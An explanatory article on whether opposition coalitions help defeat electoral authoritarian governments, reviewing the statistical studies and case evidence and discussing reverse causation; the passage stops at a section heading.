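# Opposition Coalitions That Defeated Electoral Authoritarian Regimes

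## Elections that governments rarely lose, and what it means to unite against them

An electoral authoritarian regime is a government that holds multiparty elections but uses state power to make its own defeat unlikely. Opposition parties can legally campaign and win some votes and seats, but they seldom take office. Scholars and the organisations that fund democracy programmes abroad have put their hopes in opposition coalitions, in which rival parties agree before an election to back one candidate, run one list, share out districts or govern together. Several long-lived governments have fallen to such coalitions, but it is still disputed whether unity brought them down or their opponents united because the governments were already failing.

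*Democracy Report 2026*, the V-Dem Institute's yearly survey (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. According to the analysis site Re: Russia, which used V-Dem's figures, 57 of the autocracies, with 3.8 billion inhabitants, are electoral autocracies, which hold multiparty elections. The other 35, with 2.3 billion, are closed autocracies, where no multiparty election decides who governs, even on paper.

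Electoral authoritarian regimes became common only after the Cold War, when Western governments began to tie aid and loans to the holding of elections. *Competitive Authoritarianism* (Levitsky and Way 2010) reports that sub-Saharan Africa had 29 states with a single legal party in 1989 and none in 1994. Donors often asked for little beyond the vote itself, so a ruler could satisfy them and still control television, the courts and the treasury. Elections can also help a ruling party. *Uniting Against Autocrats* (Wahman 2012) reviews research on Mexico, where the governing party used elections to distribute posts among its members, measure its real support, draw opponents into legal politics, and win by margins that discouraged ambitious politicians from joining other parties.

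### How a government tilts the vote

Levitsky and Way define democracy by five criteria: free and fair elections, votes for all adults, broad civil liberties, no army, clergy or other unelected body with power over the elected government, and a reasonably level playing field. They added the last criterion to an older list because a government can make an election very unfair without stuffing ballot boxes or closing newspapers. If the president's business friends own every major television station, the opposition cannot reach most voters, even though he has arguably violated nobody's civil liberties.

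Money is often the government's largest advantage. Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI), in power from 1929 to 2000, admitted to spending 13 times as much as its two main rivals together in 1994, in an election whose count was technically clean. In Taiwan, the Kuomintang drew on a business empire worth $4.5 billion and outspent its opponents by more than 50 to 1. A government can also deprive the opposition of money. Under President Kuchma, Ukrainian tax inspectors routinely targeted firms that financed the opposition.

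On media, Levitsky and Way give the example of Peru under Alberto Fujimori, where the intelligence service paid private television stations up to $1.5 million a month to limit their coverage of opposition parties. Censorship is still the tool governments use most. Nord and colleagues found it in 32 of the 44 countries that were becoming more autocratic in 2025.

Courts and electoral commissions matter because they settle disputes over the rules. Malaysian judges resolved a split in the ruling party in Prime Minister Mahathir's favour in 1988, and a decade later let him imprison his main rival, Anwar Ibrahim, on dubious charges. Libel suits are an easier way to use the courts against critics. By 1997 Croatia's independent newspapers faced more than 230 government-sponsored suits. Governments also harass opponents and arrest them selectively. At the extreme, coercion made some districts of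 Cambodia and Zimbabwe unsafe for opposition activists.

Fraud is the best known of these tools and often supplements the others. Levitsky and Way estimate that it accounted for about 10 percent of the vote in Serbia in 2000 and Ukraine in 2004, which is enough to reverse a result without making voting pointless.

The political scientist Andreas Schedler's "menu of manipulation," which Wahman adopts with one reservation, lists seven ways rulers manipulate elections. One is to limit voters' choices by excluding opposition parties or fragmenting them. A divided opposition may therefore be partly the government's doing, and not every failure to unite should be blamed on the vanity or stupidity of opposition leaders.

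### Competitive and hegemonic regimes

How much an opposition could achieve by uniting depends on how unfair the elections are. In a competitive authoritarian regime, the contest is unfair but the opposition has a real chance of winning. Levitsky and Way describe officials in these regimes who fear defeat and have to work to prevent it. If the opposition wins the vote, the rulers must either leave office or steal the election openly, which risks isolation abroad and conflict at home. In a hegemonic regime, the ruling party wins by such large margins that politicians on both sides know before the campaign starts that it has no realistic chance of losing. Levitsky and Way's examples are Egypt, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan after the Cold War.

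Scholars classify hegemonic regimes differently. Levitsky and Way group them with closed regimes as full authoritarianism, since neither leaves the opposition a legal route to power. In *The Logic of Electoral Authoritarianism*, Schedler instead separates rulers who stage multiparty elections for the highest offices from those who do not, so both hegemonic and competitive regimes count as electoral authoritarian. This wider usage better suits the study of coalitions because a country can move between hegemonic and competitive authoritarianism under the same ruling party, as Mexico did in the PRI's last years.

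Statistical work needs a numerical cutoff between competitive and hegemonic regimes. Brownlee's *Portents of Pluralism* uses the ruling party's dominance. Roughly, a regime is competitive if the largest party won less than 75 percent of the seats, and hegemonic if it won more. The rule is clear and easy to apply, but its result can depend on whether the opposition cooperated. Where each district elects only the candidate with the most votes, a divided opposition lets the ruling party win more seats, so a government with the same popular support could fall on either side of the line.

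### What counts as a coalition

Wahman uses the political scientist Sona Golder's definition of a pre-electoral coalition, which is the usual one. Parties form a coalition if their leaders tell voters that they will govern together after a victory, or if they run under a single name with joint lists or nomination agreements. In practice, this definition covers several rather different bargains.

Opposition parties may agree on a joint presidential candidate. Because only one person can be president, the leaders who stand aside usually want something else in exchange, such as ministries or the vice-presidency, and must trust the winner to deliver. In parliamentary elections, the parties may run a joint list, which means negotiating whose names go near the top. They may instead divide the districts, with each party withdrawing its candidates where a partner is stronger. Every party then keeps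 its own name and organisation, but local politicians have to give up seats they hoped to win. A pledge to govern together requires less of the parties during the campaign, since they can keep competing for votes while assuring the public that they will form a government if they win.

A runoff endorsement comes later than any of these. Some countries hold a second round between the two leading candidates when nobody wins a majority in the first, and the eliminated candidates can then support the remaining challenger. By then, voters have settled the hardest question of who should lead the opposition. Golder's wording does not clearly cover these late endorsements, and a researcher who leaves them out will record some united oppositions as divided.

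All of these are deals between party leaders. Opposition voters can also unite without a deal, by deserting the weaker parties for the strongest one. In Hungary in April 2026, a single new party won where a six-party alliance had lost in 2022. Wahman generally does not distinguish between coordination among parties and an opposition that runs as one party. He sees no obvious reason why the two should affect democratization differently, and he cites the economist Anthony Downs, for whom a party is itself a coalition. That is defensible for his purpose, but much less so for judging whether agreements between rivals work, because every victory by a single strong party then counts as evidence for alliances that nobody made. A party that has gathered the opposition vote on its own has no partners to compensate and no promises to them that it could break after the election.

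The case for uniting is at bottom arithmetic. Suppose that a ruling party has 40 percent of the vote and two opposition parties have 35 and 25, and that the country uses plurality voting, under which the candidate with most votes wins, majority or no majority. The ruling party wins, although 60 percent of voters chose someone else. If the two rivals had backed one candidate, and all their voters had followed, they would have won by 60 to 40. (Other electoral rules change the sum, and with it the incentive to unite.)

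The alliance's initial lead of 20 points assumes that all its parties' voters support it. Each point of support that stays at home reduces the lead by one, and each point that switches to the ruling party reduces it by two, because the alliance loses a point and the ruling party gains one. The alliance can therefore still win if it loses fewer than 20 points to abstention alone, or fewer than 10 to defection alone. Fraud also reduces the lead. If officials add fake ballots worth 10 points to the ruling party's total, the lead falls to 10 even if every opposition voter supports the alliance.

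Voters may hesitate to support an alliance of parties with very different policies. Wahman gives the hypothetical example of a social democratic party that has promised workers more protection and a neo-liberal party that has promised employers less regulation. Any programme they agree on will be some distance from what either party's supporters wanted, and parties that accept distant partners may lose credibility. He thinks this matters less where parties win votes with jobs, contracts and local favours, since supporters of one patron need not object to the clients of another. But these favours are limited, so a larger alliance means a smaller share for each group. Only about one in five of the competitive authoritarian elections in Wahman's sample had a coordinated opposition.

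### Losing office and becoming democratic

Turnover means the incumbent or ruling party loses the election and leaves office. Democratization is a lasting rise in political competition and civil liberties. Journalists covering an election night tend to treat the two as the same event, and several scholars have done the same.

Levitsky and Way followed 35 competitive authoritarian regimes from 1990 to 2008. The rulers or their chosen successors stayed in power in ten of them. Authoritarian incumbents lost power at least once in the other 25, though not always through an election. Fifteen of those 25 countries became democracies. In the ten that did not, new governments inherited a skewed playing field and politicised state institutions, and used them against their own opponents.

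Wahman's explanation is that a party benefits more from fair elections when it is in opposition than when it is in office. When Leonid Kuchma challenged the incumbent president of Ukraine in 1994, the government temporarily shut down a television station that supported him. He won, and soon disbanded the broadcasting council that his predecessor had appointed. By the time he left office in 2004, his own administration had severely censored public and private media, and critical journalists had suffered harassment or disappeared. Kuchma need not have changed his mind about anything, because fair elections help the weaker side and he was no longer on that side once he took office.

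Much of a country's democratization can also happen before the ruling party loses power and help to cause that loss. Wahman accepts an account of Mexico in which privatisation shrank the part of the economy that the PRI controlled. This left the party with fewer favours to hand out and made the contest more equal before the PRI lost the presidency in 2000.

Definitions can obscure whether an electoral turnover brings democracy. In an influential scheme, Adam Przeworski and his collaborators in effect date democracy from the moment a government loses an election and hands over power, so a turnover brings democracy by definition. A milder form of the problem affects the best-known statistical study of coalitions, Howard and Roessler's *Liberalizing Electoral Outcomes in Competitive Authoritarian Regimes* (2006). According to Brownlee, they code an election as liberalizing if, in the same year,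 the country's score on the Polity index of political institutions rises by at least three points and its Freedom House political rights rating, on which lower numbers mean more freedom, falls by at least one. Wahman objects that such indices tend to improve whenever an election produces a change of government. Researchers who use them may therefore be counting the same turnover twice.

### The evidence and its weak points

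Cross-national statistics can compare hundreds of elections and are the only way to learn whether coalitions generally win more often. But parties do not unite at random. If they unite mainly when a government looks beatable, coalitions will be associated with victories even if they do not cause them. Official election results are also unreliable data. Schedler writes the official result as v = p × i, where v is the recorded vote, p is what citizens actually prefer, and i is the integrity of the election, which equals 1 when the count and the campaign are honest. Researchers can observe only v, so they cannot tell from a ruling party's official 55 percent whether the party is popular or good at cheating.

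Bargaining theory explains why leaders who would gain from an alliance may still refuse one. But many of the standard models assume that parties and voters fall on a left-right scale, which makes their predictions less reliable where people vote for a patron or an ethnic group. Survey experiments test cause and effect directly by randomly assigning respondents to see different alliances and comparing their answers. However, the choices are hypothetical, so respondents don't face the risks of a real vote, such as losing a job.

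Case histories can trace in sequence the offers, quarrels and defections that statistics reduce to a yes or no. Their weakness is selection, since a scholar who picks a famous victory already knows the outcome, and scholars write fewer books about coalitions that failed quietly. Evidence about what follows a victory accumulates slowly, and conclusions depend on when a study ends. Brownlee's table lists Kenya as an electoral democracy from 2002 to 2006, after a coalition defeated its ruling party. Levitsky and Way, whose account runs to 2008, put Kenya among the countries where a change of government did not change the regime.

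## How often coalitions win: the cross-national statistics

Scholars blamed divided oppositions for the survival of authoritarian governments before anyone had tested the idea across many countries. According to Wahman, Howard and Roessler ran the first such test in 2006 and concluded that opposition unity mattered more than anything else to whether an authoritarian election led to democratization. The results of later studies, which cover other periods and many more elections, agree that united oppositions do better than divided ones, at least against some governments, but the size of the advantage is very uncertain.

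### Howard and Roessler's fifty elections

Howard and Roessler studied why some unfair elections leave a country freer, combining statistics with a case study of Kenya. In *Presidential Succession and Democratic Transitions*, Baturo (2007) uses data they shared with him and describes how they chose their cases. Their sample has 50 presidential and parliamentary elections from 1990 to 2002, and some countries appear two or three times. Using Freedom House's ratings, which run from 1 (freest) to 7 (least free), they excluded democracies, rated 2 or better, and closed autocracies, rated 7. They also excluded founding elections, the first a country holds under multiparty rules, and elections in which the winner took more than 70 percent of the vote.

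The 70 percent rule was meant to exclude hegemonic regimes, but it selects elections partly by their results. Baturo considers the cutoff rather arbitrary. Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe won 92.8 percent in 1996, after his two main challengers had withdrawn in protest, and only 56.2 percent in 2002, although Freedom House rated the country as less free by then. President Akayev of Kyrgyzstan won 74.5 percent in 2000, which kept that election out of Howard and Roessler's sample, but he lost power after the 2005 elections. The sample omits any opposition that lost by 75 to 25, whether it had formed a coalition or was divided. These 50 elections therefore provide little evidence about how coalitions fare against the strongest governments.

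Howard and Roessler define a "liberalizing electoral outcome" by a country's Polity and Freedom House ratings, so an election can count as one even if the opposition loses. Baturo's extended version of the data counts Ghana in 1996, when the opposition gained ground in the legislature but President Rawlings won re-election. It also counts Peru in 2000, when Alberto Fujimori won a third term before protests drove him from office. It does not count Iran in 1997, although the reformist Mohammad Khatami defeated the government's conservative candidate to succeed the departing president.

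Howard and Roessler's model has eight explanatory variables: opposition unity, whether the sitting leader stood for re-election, the number of anti-government demonstrations in the election year and the year before, economic growth, foreign investment, foreign aid, civil liberties before the vote, and whether the country had recently become freer. Baturo reports that three of these had statistically significant effects, meaning they were too large to attribute easily to chance: unity, the leader's absence from the ballot, and demonstrations.

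Baturo's re-estimate gives an idea of how large the coalition effect might be. He kept the 35 presidential elections from the original sample and added 55 more, some of them in hegemonic regimes. Of these 90 elections, held between 1990 and 2004, 20 had a liberalizing outcome. In four versions of a logistic regression, which holds the other variables in the model constant, the estimated odds of liberalization are between about 6 and 10 times as high when the opposition is united.

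In Baturo's most complete model, an average election has an 8 percent chance of a liberalizing outcome. If such an election gained a coalition and nothing else changed, his estimate, converted from odds to a probability, implies a chance of about 33 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval is very wide, from about 11 to 67 percent. The model has many variables but only twenty liberalizing elections, so a handful of those elections could change the estimate substantially.

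Baturo also found that the government's candidate received a vote share 3.9 points lower in the first or only round against a united opposition, but given the margin of error, this difference could be due to chance. This is consistent with his other result, because an alliance can win by combining its members' votes without taking any from the ruling party. Another cross-national study, *When you come at the king*, finds that coalitions are associated with stronger opposition performance overall, as one would expect if their main effect is to combine votes.

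### Why the type of regime should matter

Howard and Roessler excluded hegemonic regimes. Donno (2013) included them in *Elections and Democratization in Authoritarian Regimes*, so she could ask whether coalitions are equally useful against every kind of authoritarian government. Her dataset covers 177 elections from 1990 to 2007, and her outcome is whether the country became an electoral democracy by Freedom House's classification. She counts 18 such transitions in competitive regimes and seven in hegemonic ones.

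Brownlee had already found that competitive regimes were more likely than other authoritarian regimes to give way to electoral democracy. Donno agrees that competitive regimes are more open to change because their incumbents are weaker, but argues that this weakness matters only when somebody actively pressures the government. The pressure can come from an opposition coalition, or from foreign governments and organisations that make aid or other benefits conditional on reform. On this view, coalitions matter in competitive regimes but not in hegemonic ones. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of a coalition depends on the type of regime.

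The arithmetic of plurality voting makes this interaction plausible. Uniting can change the winner only if the government has more votes than its strongest single rival and fewer than all its rivals combined. If the government's official share is 75 percent and two opposition parties have 15 and 10, their alliance gets 25 percent and loses by 50 points. It would have to win over more than 25 points' worth of the government's recorded voters, which is a much harder job than agreeing on a candidate. (Where the government invents its 75 percent, the alliance has to stop the fraud as well.)

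Unity can also change who people expect to win the election. A governor, judge or businessman who thinks a coalition might win has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Baturo describes elite groups that back several likely winners when they are unsure of their access to state money under the next ruler. Nobody needs to do this if the ruling party is certain to win, and an alliance of small parties is unlikely to put that victory in doubt on its own.

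The evidence for Donno's claim about hegemonic regimes is weaker than the evidence for her claim about competitive ones. With only seven transitions, a statistical test could easily miss a real effect. Baturo's results weakly support her claim. Across all 90 elections, the odds of liberalization were 5.6 times as high with a united opposition. When he dropped the elections in which the winner took more than 75 percent, leaving 60, the same model put the odds at about 7 times as high. But that difference is well within the margin of error, and he did not design the comparison to test whether coalitions work differently in hegemonic regimes.

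### Eighty elections against backsliding governments

*Bet on Big-Tent Opposition Electoral Coalitions to Defeat Democratic Backsliding* (Feldman and McCoy 2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute, covers a more recent period. It includes all 448 elections for a president or prime minister from 2013 to mid-2023. In 80 of these, the opposition faced a leader or party that had presided over democratic backsliding, a gradual loss of democratic quality under an elected government. Feldman and McCoy measured backsliding with V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, which rates countries from 0 to 1 on their elections, civil liberties, courts and limits on executive power. They counted a government as backsliding if the country's score had fallen from its level before the government took office by more than the uncertainty in that original rating.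 They excluded countries that had started out as closed autocracies and then become harsher.

Many of the remaining governments were not authoritarian. The 80 elections include the 2020 American election and the 2018 Czech election, as well as elections in Nicaragua and Belarus. Feldman and McCoy found that oppositions won half the time where the index was still above 0.75, but only 13 percent of the time in its bottom quarter. The overall success rates therefore combine elections in functioning democracies with elections that the opposition had very little chance of winning.

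The oppositions fall into three groups. Some formed a full coalition, in which a significant share of the opposition groups allied to remove the incumbent and the alliance was unusual for the country, for example because the partners were ideologically distant or had been hostile to one another. Others formed a partial coalition, an attempt at a full one that attracted too few partners or ended as several competing alliances. The rest formed no coalition. Oppositions won 50 percent of elections with a full coalition, 13 percent with a partial one and 23 percent with none.

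The first two percentages are based on very few elections. Feldman and McCoy name five full coalitions that won: Sri Lanka in 2015, the Gambia in 2016, the Maldives in 2018, Honduras in 2021 and Brazil in 2022. If these were all the winners, there were only ten full coalitions. Five wins in ten gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 19 to 81 percent, which includes the 23 percent success rate of oppositions without a coalition. The partial group could be as small as eight elections with one victory.

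Surprisingly, partial coalitions did worse than no coalition. Half-built alliances may disappoint voters, but the result may also reflect where these coalitions formed. Feldman and McCoy call backsliding severe when the index has fallen by at least 0.30 under the same leader or party. Only Belarus, Hungary, Tunisia, Turkey and Venezuela met this threshold, and oppositions there lost with or without a coalition. They formed full coalitions in a third of these elections and partial ones in another third. Where backsliding was mild, only about one opposition in ten formed a full coalition. Coalitions were thus overrepresented in elections that no opposition won, which lowered the average win rate for both types. Full coalitions won about twice as often as oppositions with no coalition in the whole sample, but about three times as often in the mild and moderate cases alone.

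Every opposition in the data lost under severe backsliding, but oppositions have since won in Poland and Hungary. Poland's index had fallen by 0.42 under the Law and Justice party when the opposition won in October 2023, just after the data ended. The winners had a formal pact for the Senate but formed their lower house coalition after the election. In Hungary, one of the five countries in the severe group, a single new party won in April 2026. Neither case supports the idea that only a full coalition can beat such a government.

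Feldman and McCoy conclude that oppositions usually unite too late. In countries with satisfactory press freedom, no opposition formed a full coalition. One in seven did so where press freedom was problematic, and one in four where it was worse. They suggest that parties should unite as soon as moderate backsliding becomes obvious, before the government controls so much of the media that they can no longer win. The higher success rate in mild and moderate cases gives this advice some support. But the few oppositions that united early may have had unusually good prospects or unusually cooperative leaders, so others that followed their example might not do as well.

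### What counts as a united opposition

All these studies compare united oppositions with divided ones, but they define unity differently. Donno follows Howard and Roessler's measure and requires all major opposition parties to join. Feldman and McCoy require a significant share of the opposition and an unusual alliance. Wahman uses the broadest definition because he also counts an opposition that has united in a single party.

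| Study | Elections | When the opposition counts as united | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howard and Roessler | 50 in competitive regimes, 1990–2002 | The measure that Donno later adopted | Better political ratings in the election year |
| Donno | 177 in competitive and hegemonic regimes, 1990–2007 | All major opposition parties unite | The country becomes an electoral democracy |
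| Wahman | 251 in authoritarian regimes, 1973–2004 | Parties coordinate, or the opposition runs as one party | Turnover and democratization, tested separately |
| Feldman and McCoy | 80 against backsliding incumbents, 2013 to mid-2023 | A significant share joins an unusual alliance | The incumbent leader or party loses |

Brazil's 2022 election shows how much the definition of a full coalition can matter. Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva assembled parties from the far left to the centre-right, chose a former opponent, Geraldo Alckmin, as his running mate, and defeated President Jair Bolsonaro. Feldman and McCoy count this as a full coalition, but the candidates who finished third and fourth ran against Lula in the first round and supported him only in the runoff. A researcher who required all the major opposition parties to unite before the first vote would record a victory by a divided opposition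 instead. If there were ten full coalitions with five victories, reclassifying Brazil would reduce their success rate from 50 to 44 percent (four of nine) and add a victory for divided oppositions.

Senegal's 2000 election, which falls within the period Howard and Roessler studied, is a similar case. The opposition united behind Abdoulaye Wade only after President Diouf had failed to win outright in the first round. Wade's victory is evidence for coalitions if late endorsements count as one. Otherwise, it is evidence that an opposition can manage without a coalition until the runoff.

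Feldman and McCoy count a coalition only if it is unusual. Parties that have run together for years would not qualify, however closely they cooperated, so elections with ordinary alliances may be recorded as having no coalition. If such alliances help the opposition win, their victories raise the 23 percent figure for elections without coalitions and make the benefit of uniting look smaller than it is.

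Definitions also affect how rare coalitions appear to be. About half of the elections in Sona Golder's study of Western Europe featured a pre-electoral coalition, compared with about a fifth in Wahman's sample of competitive authoritarian elections. Wahman warns that the two studies define and measure coalitions too differently for a direct comparison, so the gap may not mean that authoritarian rule makes parties less willing to cooperate.

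### What else could explain the pattern

The correlation between opposition unity and success appears in different decades and under several definitions, so it is probably not a fluke of one dataset. But half of the full coalitions Feldman and McCoy studied lost, and some divided oppositions won, so unity is neither sufficient nor necessary for victory.

The effect of the coalitions themselves is much harder to estimate, because elections with a coalition may differ from those without one in other ways that could produce the victories. One obvious possibility is the retirement of a long-serving president. In Baturo's data, liberalizing outcomes followed 12 of the 23 elections in which the sitting president did not run (52 percent), but only 8 of the 67 in which he did (12 percent). Baturo argues that an appointed successor is weaker, and that politicians and businessmen unsure of their place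 under him may back someone else. If opposition parties also find it easier to unite against a newcomer, a simple comparison will overstate the coalition's effect by including some of the effect of the president's departure. These effects are hard to separate in a case like Kenya in 2002, which had a coalition, a retiring president and a split ruling party.

Howard and Roessler's model and Baturo's later one reduce this problem by adjusting for the president's absence. Feldman and McCoy report separate percentages by severity of backsliding but make no other adjustment. In Honduras in 2021, for example, Xiomara Castro's coalition defeated a governing party with highly visible corruption scandals. The percentages cannot separate the effect of her alliance with Salvador Nasralla, who withdrew and became her running mate, from that of the scandals.

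Adjusting for more variables can make an estimate less accurate. If a coalition encourages people to demonstrate, and the demonstrations help open up the regime, then controlling for demonstrations removes part of the coalition's effect. Howard and Roessler's measure covers protests from the whole election year, so it can even include those held after the vote. Controlling for demonstrations could therefore make the estimate for coalitions too low, though other problems could make it too high.

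Researchers would most like to control for the government's real strength before the coalition formed. They can measure economic growth and press freedom, but they cannot easily tell whether the police would obey an order to fire or how many loyal voters have privately changed their minds. Opposition leaders may know more about this than any dataset shows, and can use that knowledge to decide whether to unite. Wahman's larger study, *Opposition Coalitions and Democratization by Election* (2013), confirms that coordinated oppositions win more often, but also finds that coalitions are more likely where the opposition already has a realistic chance of winning.

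## Do coalitions cause defeats, or form when regimes are already weak?

A weakening regime may bring its opponents together, and observers may then credit their unity for its fall, a problem called reverse causation. Van de Walle (2005), in *When do Oppositions Coalesce into Electoral Autocracies*, raised it with African cases a year before Howard and Roessler published their statistics. He reviewed the usual explanations for why oppositions stay divided, including electoral rules, ethnic and regional divisions, personal rivalries and government efforts to split them. He then asked whether these factors explain outcomes at all, or whether oppositions unite because they are likely to succeed.

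### The tipping game

Van de Walle developed this idea in a chapter called *Tipping Games*. For example, a regional politician who can deliver a few thousand votes has good reason to stay with the ruling party as long as everyone expects it to win, since it controls the jobs and contracts his supporters want. Small opposition parties have little reason to unite either. Wahman points out that they can run alone, win some seats in their home areas, and perhaps accept a ministry from the government afterwards.

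A sign of weakness, such as a recession or a quarrel over who will succeed the president, changes these calculations. A few members of the ruling party leave, bringing votes and money to the opposition and showing others that well-informed insiders think the government could lose. Once victory is credible, opposition leaders have offices to bargain over and a reason to fear being left out of the winning alliance. They unite, and their agreement persuades more of the government's supporters to leave. This is a tipping game because each politician's best choice depends on how many others have already moved, so a small initial change can produce a very large one.

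The theory is mainly about where the sequence begins. The coalition comes late, when much of the damage to the government has already happened, but it could still affect the outcome. If the last defections happen only because the opposition has united, a government with the same troubles might survive against a divided opposition.

*Opposing Power* (2022) agrees that alliances depend on how vulnerable opposition leaders think the regime is, but adds that these leaders must also believe they need one another. When a regime is consistently dominant, its opponents avoid full alliances and at most agree not to run in the same districts.

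### A correlation without an effect

Coalitions can appear to cause defeats even when they have no effect, if they form more often against weak governments. Suppose weak governments hold 50 elections and strong ones hold 150. Weak governments lose 60 percent of the time and strong ones 10 percent, whether or not the opposition unites. Opposition leaders can see which governments are weak, so they form coalitions against 70 percent of the weak ones and 20 percent of the strong ones. In this hypothetical example, governments lose about 37 percent of elections against a coalition and 16 percent of the rest.

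| Government | Elections with a coalition | Opposition wins | Elections without a coalition | Opposition wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (50) | 35 | 21 (60%) | 15 | 9 (60%) |
| Strong (150) | 30 | 3 (10%) | 120 | 12 (10%) |
| All (200) | 65 | 24 (37%) | 135 | 21 (16%) |

In the example, coalitions win 37 percent of the time and divided oppositions win 16 percent, even though forming a coalition has no effect on any election. The whole difference arises because more than half of the coalitions face weak governments, compared with one in nine divided oppositions. Feldman and McCoy found a proportionally similar gap in real elections.

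A researcher who knew which governments were weak could compare coalitions with divided oppositions facing equally weak governments, and the false effect would disappear. But researchers have only rough indicators of weakness, such as economic growth. Suppose the indicator classifies 80 percent of governments correctly in each group. Among governments classified as weak, coalitions would still win about 51 percent of the time and divided oppositions 27 percent. Among those classified as strong, the figures would be about 21 and 12 percent. Even after adjusting for this fairly good indicator, the researcher would conclude that coalitions nearly double the opposition's chances.

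### Wahman's test on 251 elections

Wahman's *Opposition Coalitions and Democratization by Election* covers 251 authoritarian elections in 86 countries from 1973 to 2004, about five times as many elections as Howard and Roessler studied. Wahman tested opposition victory and democratization as separate outcomes and examined what leads oppositions to coordinate.

Wahman writes that coordination raises the predicted probability of an opposition victory by 29 percent. He probably means 29 percentage points, since political scientists usually report the difference between two predicted probabilities this way. A 10 percent chance of winning would then become 39 percent. If he meant a relative increase, it would rise only to about 13 percent.

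The results for democracy are less encouraging. Coordination at first seems to make countries more democratic, as Howard and Roessler had found, but the effect disappears once Wahman controls for whether the opposition won. Alone, this is only a weak objection to coalitions, because winning is the main way they could be expected to help, and controlling for victory removes that benefit from the estimate. A stronger objection is that the effect also disappears when Wahman includes the year after the election. He therefore calls the benefit of coalitions an "alternation effect", meaning that they help to change the government, but the accompanying rise in democracy ratings soon fades.

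Wahman also found that coalitions form more often when economic growth is low, as one would expect if oppositions unite against governments in trouble. His earlier study of 111 competitive authoritarian regimes similarly found that oppositions were more likely to form coalitions when they had better prospects of defeating the government. But they were also more likely to do so when their policies differed clearly from the government's, which has no obvious connection with the government's strength. Some coalitions may therefore form for reasons other than expected victory, and these are the most useful for estimating the effect of unity.

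Growth is only a rough guide to a government's prospects, and Wahman accepts that he could not measure the chances of a turnover perfectly. To check his results, he conducted 24 interviews in Nairobi in 2010, half of them with current or former members of parliament or ministers. The Kenyan evidence supported his view that parties in a patronage-based system tend to stay apart until victory looks feasible. Interviews show what politicians believed better than growth figures do, though some interviewees were recalling decisions made many years earlier.

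Counting a single dominant opposition party as a united opposition is a more serious problem. Voters may have deserted smaller opposition parties because they thought the dominant one could win. In such cases, the measure of unity partly reflects the opposition's popularity, which can itself contribute to victory, so the estimated effect of coordination could be too large.

Ghana's 2000 election complicates the argument that oppositions unite because the regime is already weak. The New Patriotic Party won that election after staying together as a single party since 1992 through repeated defeats, so its leaders cannot have united because the government looked weak in 2000. But their unity alone can't explain why they lost in the 1990s and won in 2000. Something else had changed, though a divided opposition might have been unable to take advantage of it.

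Wahman considers it "too crude" to attribute the link between coordination and turnover entirely to government weakness, because parties coordinate to improve their chances, and pooling their votes and resources does improve them. But he recommends looking for the causes of a government's defeat further back than the moment its opponents sign an agreement.

### When governments that attack democracy lose

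*When Do Autocratizing Incumbents Lose Elections?*, a preprint by Hern and Jacob, studies governments instead of their opponents. It examines 105 elections in 63 countries from 1995 to 2024 in which a leader or party stood for re-election while eroding democracy. The incumbents lost 30 of them: 22 of 54 in democracies (41 percent), but only 8 of 51 in autocracies (16 percent).

Hern and Jacob distinguish the scope of an attack on democracy, meaning how many institutions the government is undermining, from its visibility. Jailing an opposition leader or closing a newspaper is highly visible. Packing a court or rewriting the rules on media ownership may do as much harm, but voters are less likely to notice it or recognise it as undemocratic. They find that visibility predicts defeat and scope does not. An increase of one standard deviation in visible repression, roughly the gap between a typical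 case and a fairly high one, goes with a chance of defeat that is 15 percentage points higher in democracies and 8 points higher in autocracies.

Governments were also more likely to lose where courts and legislatures could still restrain them, including in autocracies. Hern and Jacob attribute defeat to the erosion of these checks in a short summary, but their estimates show the opposite. Judges who can still rule against the government may protect opposition candidates and the vote count, which would make it harder for an unpopular government to stay in office after losing the vote.

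Hern and Jacob compare ten predictors, but opposition coalitions are not among them. They measure the opposition's strength, including its share of votes and seats, only to check whether strong oppositions provoke visible repression, and they find less of it where the opposition was stronger. Their study therefore cannot show whether the winning oppositions would have lost if divided, or whether coalitions make a difference after accounting for repression and checks on the executive.

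Some conditions could produce both a coalition and a defeat. The arrest of a popular politician might anger voters and also convince rival leaders that any of them could be next. If so, a comparison that leaves out the arrest would attribute to the coalition votes that the government lost because of the arrest. Independent courts might likewise make it safer for parties to negotiate and harder for the government to steal the election.

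Some of Hern and Jacob's results also complicate the argument from weakness. In autocracies, they find no relationship between economic growth and defeat. If growth has little effect on who wins, Wahman's finding that low growth encourages coalitions cannot explain much of their success. But the two samples differ a lot, and with only eight defeats in autocracies, a real effect of growth would be easy to miss. Hern and Jacob also find that visible repression tends to increase after a government's approval rating has been high. This suggests that some governments weaken themselves through overconfidence, which makes their later weakness hard for an opposition to predict.

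### Why both accounts may be right

Weakness may be necessary for a government's defeat but not sufficient. In Kenya in 1992, Daniel arap Moi won re-election with only 36 percent of the vote because his main opponents had divided the largest ethnic groups among themselves. He won again in 1997 with 40 percent. Since most voters rejected him both times, his survival is hard to explain without the opposition's division. Howard and Roessler credit the opposition's victory in 2002 to its organisation, because its share of the presidential vote was about the same as before. By then, however, Moi was retiring and his party had split.

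The invented example fits this view with one change. Suppose that coalitions still make no difference against strong governments, but that a weak government loses 75 percent of the time to a coalition and 25 percent of the time to a divided opposition. If coalitions form in 70 percent of the elections against weak governments, those governments still lose 60 percent of the time overall, as before. A researcher who knew only how often weak and strong governments lost could not tell whether unity made no difference or tripled the opposition's chances against a weak government.

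The raw figures for coalitions would be about 45 percent against 12, instead of 37 against 16. But nobody knows in advance which pair to expect, because there is no reliable list of weak governments. Both accounts predict that coalitions will win more often and that most of their victories will come against vulnerable governments. They differ on what would have happened to the same government if the opposition had stayed divided.

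Weak governments may also try unusually hard to prevent coalitions. *Democratic Subversion*, which combines a formal model with data on African presidential elections from 1990 to 2016, argues that incumbents can split the opposition by giving some of its politicians cabinet posts. Others then run separately in the hope of receiving a post themselves. In the model, weaker incumbents are more likely to do this, even though it risks angering members of the ruling party who wanted the jobs. If this is common, some of the most beatable governments will face divided oppositions, and simple comparisons will make coalitions look less useful than they are. Reverse causation therefore may not always exaggerate their effect. A moderately weak government might win over rivals with posts, while one that everyone expects to fall might find that rivals refuse them, but the existing statistics are too coarse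 to show such a turning point.

### Separating unity from weakness

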